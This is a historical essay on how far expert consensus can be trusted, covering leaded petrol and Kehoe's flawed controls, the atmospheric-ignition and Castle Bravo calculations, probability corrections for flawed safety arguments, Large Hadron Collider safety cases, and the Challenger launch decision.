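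The companies' main scientific witness was Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Kehoe promised that sales would stop at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said that nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinions". M. DeM. Touart, whose hospital had treated survivors of the New Jersey disaster, instead wanted leaded petrol kept off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

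Kehoe's rule prevailed, and it made the experts seem to agree more than they did, because someone who thinks a product is safe and someone who worries about it can both accept that nobody has proved harm. Frederick Flinn, who was studying the additive for the Ethyl Corporation, wrote privately that there was some hazard and that unprejudiced people should study its extent. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department privately sympathised with the view that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions. But he wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* reporting "complete safety" so far as public health was concerned. Rosner and Markowitz found that Hayhurst was also a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, so anyone who treated the journal as an independent source would have counted the company's view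 twice.

### The committee that found no grounds for a ban

The conference asked for an independent inquiry, and the Surgeon General appointed seven medical and scientific experts. They studied 252 men in Ohio: 134 who drove cars on leaded petrol or worked in garages and filling stations that handled it, 57 who did similar work without it, and 61 who worked in factories with known exposure to lead dust. In January 1926, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues) reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

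Kovarik thinks some committee members leaned towards industry, but Edsall, one of the strongest sceptics at the conference, also signed the report. The committee acknowledged that it had examined few men after a fairly short exposure, and warned that much wider use of leaded petrol might create a hazard it had not seen. It urged Congress to pay for further research.

Even this independent committee relied on the developer for an important number. In a test by the Ethyl Corporation's laboratory, about 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. From that result, one member estimated that people would breathe air containing about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. But an engine can't keep storing lead indefinitely, so the test understated what cars would emit over their lifetimes. By the 1960s city air contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, over fifty times the estimate, though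 traffic had also grown enormously.

Newspapers widely took the committee's finding to mean that leaded petrol was safe. The government did not fund the follow-up research, and the Public Health Service accepted Kehoe's proposal that industry pay for it.

### One laboratory's reasoning

*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how the lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. Kehoe was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He told the university's president that the laboratory was "the only source of new information" on health standards for lead.

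Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed lead from soil, food and water, and that the body could cope with it. Volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts for months or years, and Kehoe concluded that they generally came to excrete as much as they took in. He also argued that lead did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults, and that the public was far below it. But he counted only recognisable lead poisoning as harm, so lead could still have done subtler damage below his threshold.

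The claim that body lead was natural depended on the control groups, which were the weakest part of the work. In an early experiment, Kehoe put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated. Three treated animals contained 2.1 to 2.55 milligrams of lead, and three untreated ones contained 2.0 to 2.1. Kehoe told the 1925 conference that the animals had shared a room with returned cans of tetraethyl lead, and that dust from the cans had spoiled the experiment by contaminating both groups.

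Kehoe drew a different conclusion when his human controls also contained lead. Some were workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead but worked near people who did. Others were ten men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where he believed nobody had sold leaded petrol. Other scientists at the conference objected immediately. Edsall suspected a technical error or an exposure Kehoe had overlooked. Joseph Aub of Harvard reported finding lead in the bones of only seven of 26 amputees, most of whom had a known past exposure. Kehoe later found lead in villagers in Mexico too, but they cooked in and ate from pottery containing lead.

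Kehoe's comparisons could not show how much of the lead that workers and controls had in common was natural and how much came from general pollution. A worker's body contains lead from both of those sources and from the job. Subtracting the controls' lead from the workers' lead leaves only the lead from the job, however many groups are compared.

The measurements were real. *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards*, by Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak, refers to studies going back to 1924. In Columbus, the examining doctor did not know the men's work histories, and the laboratory staff knew neither those histories nor the examination results. Kehoe may also have been more accurate than Aub about how many ordinary Americans had lead in their bodies. His mistake was to treat a common level of lead as natural and harmless.

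### What an observer in 1950 could have known

An observer in 1950 who asked twenty doctors and officials about leaded petrol might have heard twenty reassurances, but nearly all of them would have relied on Kehoe's data, so they amounted to roughly one independent opinion. Those data were good evidence that ordinary exposure seldom caused classic lead poisoning, but not that the lead in people's bodies was natural, because his controls would have had lead in their bodies either way.

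The observer could have found most of this in print. The 1925 proceedings included the spoiled experiment and the objections to the human controls, and the 1926 report included the committee's doubts and its request for public research. Conditions had also clearly changed in the way the committee had feared. The 300 million gallons that companies sold before the conference contained roughly 1,000 tons of tetraethyl lead in total. By the early 1950s, according to Nriagu, manufacturers were using more than 100,000 tons of lead a year to make it.

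But the observer could not have known how much lead people had absorbed before industry began to spread it. Methods for measuring such small amounts became widely available in the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. Nobody in 1950 could have been sure that leaded petrol was harming the public. Still, the experts' agreement was little reason to think it safe, so the observer's estimate of the danger should have stayed close to what long experience with lead dust in other trades suggested.

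### An outsider with a different method

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), was using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth when he found much more lead in his chemicals and samples than theory predicted. To keep lead out, he filtered the laboratory's air, purified the water and chemicals, and had everyone wear gowns and masks. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, explains that lead in the air and chemicals of other laboratories raised all their readings, including the baseline.

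In a paper of September 1965, Patterson distinguished typical levels of lead from natural levels, which existed before people mined and smelted it. He estimated the natural levels from geochemistry, so he didn't need to find people unexposed to pollution. He put the natural level in air at about 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, some 2,000 times less than in city air in the 1960s. A Caltech comparison puts the lead that people absorb from food at 1 microgram a day in natural conditions and 20 in typical ones. Patterson thought that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. He later supported the argument with measurements of Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and mummies from before the Iron Age.

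Patterson could see the error because his work did not depend on Kehoe's controls, instruments or funding. But his evidence of contamination was more direct than his evidence of harm. His claim that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult" was partly an inference, and only later studies established that low levels of lead impair children's performance on psychological tests.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper and recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. At a Senate hearing the next year, he said there was "not the slightest evidence" that drivers or traffic policemen were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. Patterson testified a week later. He lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute after challenging the industry. Penalties like these can discourage other dissenters and so make a consensus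 look stronger.

The agreement also persisted on official panels. When the National Research Council reviewed airborne lead for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), it left Patterson out and had scientists from the lead industry draft parts of the report. The report, published in 1972, found no conclusive evidence of harm at low levels, and the industry presented it as further evidence that its product was safe. The EPA did not rely on the report, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*.

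If most lead in the body had been natural, taking lead out of petrol should have made little difference to blood lead levels. The United States began to do so in the 1970s. *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest et al., 1983) reports, from a national health survey, that average blood lead fell by about 37% over those four years, closely following the decline in petrol lead. It concludes that this decline was the most likely explanation. Needleman reports that average blood lead in American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s.

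McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* that lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 points per person. They took children's blood-lead levels from national surveys that began in 1976, and inferred the levels of earlier generations from how much leaded petrol the country had used. They then applied a known relationship between childhood blood lead and IQ. The estimate includes lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol, and it is less certain for older people because nobody measured their blood when they were children.

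## Bomb physicists: one calculation right, one wrong

The physicists who designed the first American nuclear weapons worked in secret, whereas the scientists who vouched for leaded petrol had to argue in public. Almost nobody outside the physicists' group could check what they agreed on. They correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But designers at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, later predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would release about 6 megatons of energy (equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT), and it released 15.

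### The fear of igniting the air

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, and from fusion, the joining of light ones. Fusion needs extreme heat because nuclei repel one another, and only fast ones get close enough to join. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller pointed out that a fission bomb would supply that heat. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

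J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became the director of Los Alamos, took the problem to Arthur Compton, the head of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that, by Compton's later account, the two men decided they needed more experiments to rule the disaster out. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, went through Teller's reasoning and found unjustified assumptions in it, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. In a 1991 interview reproduced in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe recalled that a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei turned out to be "incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

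When the project tested its first bomb, at the Trinity site in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists had better evidence about how quickly the heat would escape. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that confirmed Compton's estimates of the energy a fireball loses as radiation. In October 1945, Teller wrote to a colleague that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because physicists had extrapolated further from known facts for the first test.

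### The energy balance in LA-602

In 1946, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report, LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. They compared the two rates, and where they were unsure of a quantity, their policy was to exaggerate the danger.

They concentrated on nitrogen because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. Two nitrogen nuclei can react to form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. LA-602 assumed that every reaction released this much.

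Without measurements, the three had to estimate how often the nuclei would react. In one version, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that came close enough to touch would react, however slowly they were moving. In another, they included the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart, which gave far fewer reactions at lower temperatures.

They then worked out where the energy would go. The fragments from each reaction heat other nuclei by colliding with them, but some of the energy passes to electrons. The hot electrons emit X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them, so the burning region cools.

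LA-602 called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. A fire dies out if the factor is above 1. The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, even with the exaggerated reaction rate, but it fell as the air got hotter. In a passage Wiescher quotes, LA-602 called it "disquieting" that the factor dropped to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. That temperature is more than 100 billion degrees, while Bethe put the air around a bomb at roughly a million. LA-602 also found an extra loss in very large fireballs, where escaping X-rays would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

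The report acknowledged that some more complicated kind of burning might keep itself going, and that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere, with catastrophic results worldwide. It called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Others did that work. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan prints, Teller had the physicist Gregory Breit's group redo the analysis from first principles in 1951, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion. A new accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory finally let physicists measure nitrogen fusion, and they found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke say that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. The experimenters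 therefore had little reason to favour a reassuring answer. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory published *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, which concluded that no explosion could make the Earth's air or oceans detonate.

The physicists' agreement covered only the question they had asked. LA-602 did not address the fact that neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

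### The "three in a million" figure

No known calculation supports the common claim that the bomb's designers put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. In Nautilus' retelling, Compton set it as a limit on acceptable risk, not an estimate, and the project was to go ahead only if the calculated risk was lower. In Horgan's, Compton had calculated odds slightly below one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but no known calculation supports that number either.

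The interview is doubtful because many of its quotations from Compton match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When another physicist revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities.

Bethe had been more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time magazine. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by the 1990s and played down how much concern there had been in 1945. So the physicists probably never shared an estimate of three in a million, but Bethe's later certainty is not a reliable guide to what they all thought before Trinity.

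### What outsiders could check

In July 1945, an outsider who heard about the question would have had only the physicists' word for the answer. According to Bethe, even Compton never saw the calculations. In early 1946, before the navy tested atomic bombs at sea, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to ask Bethe whether an underwater explosion might ignite the water. Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, not nuclear physics, said that to an outsider the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

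That March, Bethe (1946) published a reply to such worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine for the public. A bomb contains a lot of inert material that absorbs heat, so the air or water around it gets far less hot than its core. The centre of an ordinary star is about twenty times hotter than that air or water, and even there the main reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel, which is at least 100 trillion times too slow for an explosion. Stars keep burning because their heat escapes slowly, whereas a small pocket of hot water quickly loses its heat to the water around it.

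Bethe also explained where the argument might fail. The energies were lower than those physicists normally studied, so the calculation relied on extrapolation. But the theory had always matched experiments with light nuclei at low energies. The greatest danger was a resonance, an energy at which a reaction suddenly becomes much more likely. Bethe allowed for the strongest possible resonance, and the conditions still fell short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten.

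Stars provided a separate check. The elements in air and water are common in stars, so if they reacted easily at such temperatures, stars would have used them up or would shine more brightly. Bethe called this only "supplementary" evidence because astronomers' estimates of the temperatures inside stars depend partly on theory.

Most readers could not check the quantum mechanics, but physicists with no connection to the weapons programme could. The bomb designers' agreement was therefore much better evidence for an outsider after March 1946 than before, although their conclusion had not changed.

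### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American nuclear test. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, irradiating nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

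The 23 fishermen were 80 to 90 miles from Bikini, according to an account on the Future of Life Institute's website. About two hours after the explosion, a white ash of irradiated coral began to fall on them and continued for several hours. They returned to port with symptoms of acute radiation exposure, and one died.

The usual explanation is that the designers all made the same wrong assumption about the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). When a neutron hits a lithium-6 nucleus, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the lithium-6 content at 40%. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly expected to contribute little. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and releases another neutron.

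Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that this explanation is false. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 did not add very much to the yield. At their request, a colleague at Livermore ran that laboratory's codes on the same problem and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave at extreme pressures and temperatures. Few records explain how the designers resolved the discrepancy, so we may never know the real cause.

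The designers knew too little about lithium-7. The reaction needs fast neutrons, and laboratories had few suitable sources until the early 1950s. One of the first papers to measure it came out on the day of the test. It covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen, and its estimate was about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction. By July, Los Alamos had a figure more than six times higher, mostly from reanalysing existing measurements. Bates and Chadwick argue that physicists could have predicted the reaction from what they already knew about lithium-7. Apparently nobody on the team had put the evidence together.

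Agreement about the lithium story also adds little evidence. It appears in internal Los Alamos documents as well as popular histories, but for decades people seem to have repeated it without recalculating the yield. Results from two laboratories running different codes are better evidence, though the laboratories may share data and methods, and outsiders cannot run weapons codes to check.

The Bravo forecast was harder to get right than the ignition argument. LA-602 only had to show that one rate was larger than another, so it could exaggerate the danger at each step and check whether the conclusion still held. The Bravo designers needed an accurate number for a fuel that the United States had never tested in a bomb, and they were wrong by a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size would have exceeded LA-602's smallest safety factor of 1.6, but it would have made no practical difference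 to Bethe's factor of 100 trillion.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that is its probability if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

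P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. An outsider thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million risk from a flawed argument alone, so the outsider's total estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

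The same applies when experts call a disaster impossible, as Bethe did. Their claim makes the first term zero but leaves the second unchanged. If an outsider in 1945 had put the chance of a serious flaw in the ignition argument at 1%, and the chance of ignition given such a flaw at one in a thousand, the total would have been one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit.

Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide flaws into three kinds: a wrong theory, a model that applies the theory badly, and a mistake in the calculation. Their example of a bad model is the Castle Bravo forecast, but they rely on the lithium-7 explanation, which Bates and Chadwick later rejected.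 The forecast was still badly wrong, but nobody can now be sure which kind of error caused it.

If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument will probably raise the estimate, because almost any other estimate would be higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt could just as well lower an estimate. They also accept that their own reasoning might be flawed, but even a 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate in their example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

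The correction matters much less when experts already think a disaster is fairly likely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that people who warn about AI give probabilities "very far from tiny", and an extra one-in-a-million chance hardly changes an estimate of 10%. The correction would matter a great deal if AI developers agreed that the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion.

### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

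The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State raised similar fears before it began operating in 2000. Some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One influential analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument of about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

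The safety case turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays, high-energy particles from space, have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. But nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year.

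The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for this, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety analysis, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues' reasoning implies that an outsider can learn almost nothing from such a number, because the chance of a flaw in the argument is far larger.

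The 2008 analysis itself, by Steven Giddings and Mangano, was more informative because it included backup arguments in case earlier ones failed. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If those theories were wrong, black holes would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If the black holes were stable and uncharged, those from cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while slower ones from a collider might stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed such stars long ago, and astronomers see many very old ones.

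The evidence from these stars does not depend on black holes evaporating. It also avoids much of the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found, because people on Earth could survive to notice that distant white dwarfs were missing. It still depends on a model of how black holes absorb matter. Ord and colleagues did not think the report should settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They saw no good basis for assuming it was that low.

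They did agree that the layers made the case much stronger. But as with Knight and Leveson's separately written programs, the layers add less if they can fail together, for example because they all depend on the same wrong assumption. Adding physicists who accept that assumption can't reduce this risk, but an outsider who can read the argument may notice the assumption and look for evidence that doesn't depend on it.

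## Challenger: a unanimous recommendation that left out the engineers

Nobody seems to have objected to the Castle Bravo forecast before the test. Engineers did object before the Space Shuttle Challenger's last flight, but the officials who decided to launch never heard about it. Challenger broke up soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. By morning, a senior NASA official believed the company and the agency unanimously favoured launching.

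### The case against a cold launch

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reconstructed the argument from participants' testimony. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping through each joint between a booster's segments. At ignition the joint flexed, so the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, thought the backup ring was reliable only for the first 170 milliseconds. Cold stiffens rubber, and Boisjoly compared using a cold O-ring to trying to push a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring moved too slowly, gas might get past it after the backup could no longer seal.

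Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. On that flight, gas had blown past the primary ring in both boosters and left soot that Boisjoly described as black as coal. Thiokol's engineers therefore recommended not launching below 53°F.

Their evidence was thin. Gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot on that flight was lighter and covered less of the joint, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get better data on how cold affects the rubber. NASA also knew of two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint.

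The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and involved 34 people at Thiokol's plant in Utah, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation, and Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, supported it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, argued that the backup ring would still seal. He also objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and later acknowledged that he may have said the rule could delay the launch until April.

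### Half an hour off the line

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, and Thiokol stayed off the line for about thirty. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, told the Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol had asked for the break.

Four managers and about ten engineers were in the room in Utah. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager, began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad and Boisjoly went through photographs of the soot, and each gave up when he saw he wasn't getting through. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could lose three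 times as much rubber as on the worst flight so far and still seal, and that the backup ring would seal if the first one didn't.

By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after the caucus. But only he and Thompson vigorously opposed it, and some of the others later said they would support the decision, so the other engineers' silence is hard to interpret. The Commission nevertheless concluded that the managers had acted against their engineers' views.

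Lund explained the reversal as a change in the burden of proof. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff were trying to prove that they weren't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the staff could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held even on the day of the accident. Critics of leaded petrol had faced the same difficulty under Kehoe's rule. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer, but Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

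### What each level heard

When the teleconference resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy later testified that everyone had been free to express a view. Boisjoly was still listening in Utah, but nobody had polled the engineers. He believed that managers had the right to hear the engineers' advice and then decide.

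McDonald argued for delay while Thiokol was off the line, and again after the teleconference ended. NASA managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass his worries on as advice. But Hardy had taken one of McDonald's earlier remarks as support for launching. Just before the caucus, McDonald had reminded Kilminster of Hardy's point that the backup ring would be in position to seal.

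At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle programme. They discussed ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-ring issue was for his own level of management to resolve, and that it had done so. Earlier that evening, Reinartz's deputy had suggested telling Aldrich, and Reinartz confirmed that he had decided against it.

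At about 5 a.m., Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to William Lucas, the director of Marshall. Lucas learned that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F, but understood that Thiokol and Marshall now had "a unanimous position". He also saw a fax of the recommendation, but only Kilminster had signed it, so Lucas could not tell from it whether the engineers agreed. He told the Commission that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Aldrich said that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, and so did the launch director, the head of Kennedy and NASA's associate administrator for space flight.

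Careful wording weakened another company's warning. Rockwell, which built the Shuttle's orbiter, feared that ice from the launch pad might damage it. The president of its space division, who was in California, told his managers at Kennedy to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought launching was unsafe. At a 9 a.m. meeting, one of them told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich remembered this as a refusal to give an unqualified go-ahead because of a small extra risk. The ice did not cause the accident, and the Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous. But the president's judgment that launching was unsafe had become a minor reservation, even though no one had suppressed it.

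### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA's managers and engineers also disagreed about how dangerous the Shuttle was in general. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the high estimates and management gave the low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

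The engineers did not all agree either. An independent engineer consulting for NASA suggested that the chance of a main engine failure was 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. An outsider who asked only Rocketdyne's engineers would have heard a figure closer to management's than to the Marshall engineers'.

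The record of other rockets made management's figure hard to believe. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that they relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, their estimate was so far from the judgement of their own engineers. He suggested that management may have wanted to reassure the government to protect NASA's funding, or may have sincerely believed the figure because it communicated so badly with its engineers.

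Nobody had corrected the figure, perhaps partly because NASA had stopped calculating such risks. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a paper in NASA's archive, argues that the agency abandoned risk analysis during the Apollo moon programme because the results were disturbingly high and might alarm the public. Reports of management's number also varied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a later NASA official gave the pre-Challenger estimate as 1 in 10,000. A study for NASA immediately after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78.

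NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the probability of at least two losses in 135 flights would be about 39%. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, it would be about one in a million. Two accidents are too few to estimate the true risk precisely, and the risk changed as NASA modified the Shuttle, but they are enough to rule out management's figure.

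The engineers may also have been too optimistic. Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) used NASA's final risk model and thirty years of experience to estimate the risk of earlier flights. The estimates, which Matsumura, Haftka and Kim reproduce in *Effectiveness of Accident Investigations of the Space Shuttle for Safety Improvement*, were 1 in 12 for the first flight, 1 in 10 for Challenger's last and 1 in 90 near the end of the programme. The early estimates are probably somewhat too high. Matsumura and colleagues calculate that a risk of about 1 in 10 per flight would have given NASA a 91% chance of an accident before the 25th flight, but none occurred.

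These estimates also depend on hindsight. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) excludes what NASA learned from the two accidents and concludes that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have found a risk of roughly 1 in 50, only about a fifth of the actual risk. Much of the rest came from debris hitting the heat shield during the climb. Hamlin's model puts that risk at 1 in 22 at the time, slightly higher than the 1 in 25 risk from the boosters. Foam debris later destroyed Columbia. So polling every booster engineer in January 1986 could have prevented the Challenger launch and still missed the largest single risk.

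### Vaughan's rival explanation

Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger, reports her conclusion that NASA's managers broke no rules and did not gamble with lives they understood to be at risk. Vaughan rejects the obvious explanation for the launch, that managers under pressure knowingly took a chance with the crew's lives. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she describes this kind of explanation as amoral calculation, in which self-interest, money or politics distorts a weighing of costs and benefits and leads to intentional wrongdoing.

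Vaughan attributes the decision to the "normalization of deviance", a gradual process in which people come to treat warning signs as normal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, after each O-ring problem engineers looked for the cause and fixed it, the next Shuttle came home safely, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

Much of the Commission's evidence fits this account. Since 1982, NASA had classified the O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded a backup ring, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The booster project did not count erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never entered the log that Aldrich's office reviewed. Even the main chart Boisjoly presented the night before the launch included the reasons for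 continuing to fly in normal conditions.

Feynman had noticed the same drift. Managers said that the rings had a safety factor of three, because a test showed that they could survive erosion three times as deep as the gas had caused. Feynman compared the rings to a bridge beam that has cracked a third of the way through. Such a beam does not have a safety factor of three, because it should not have cracked at all.

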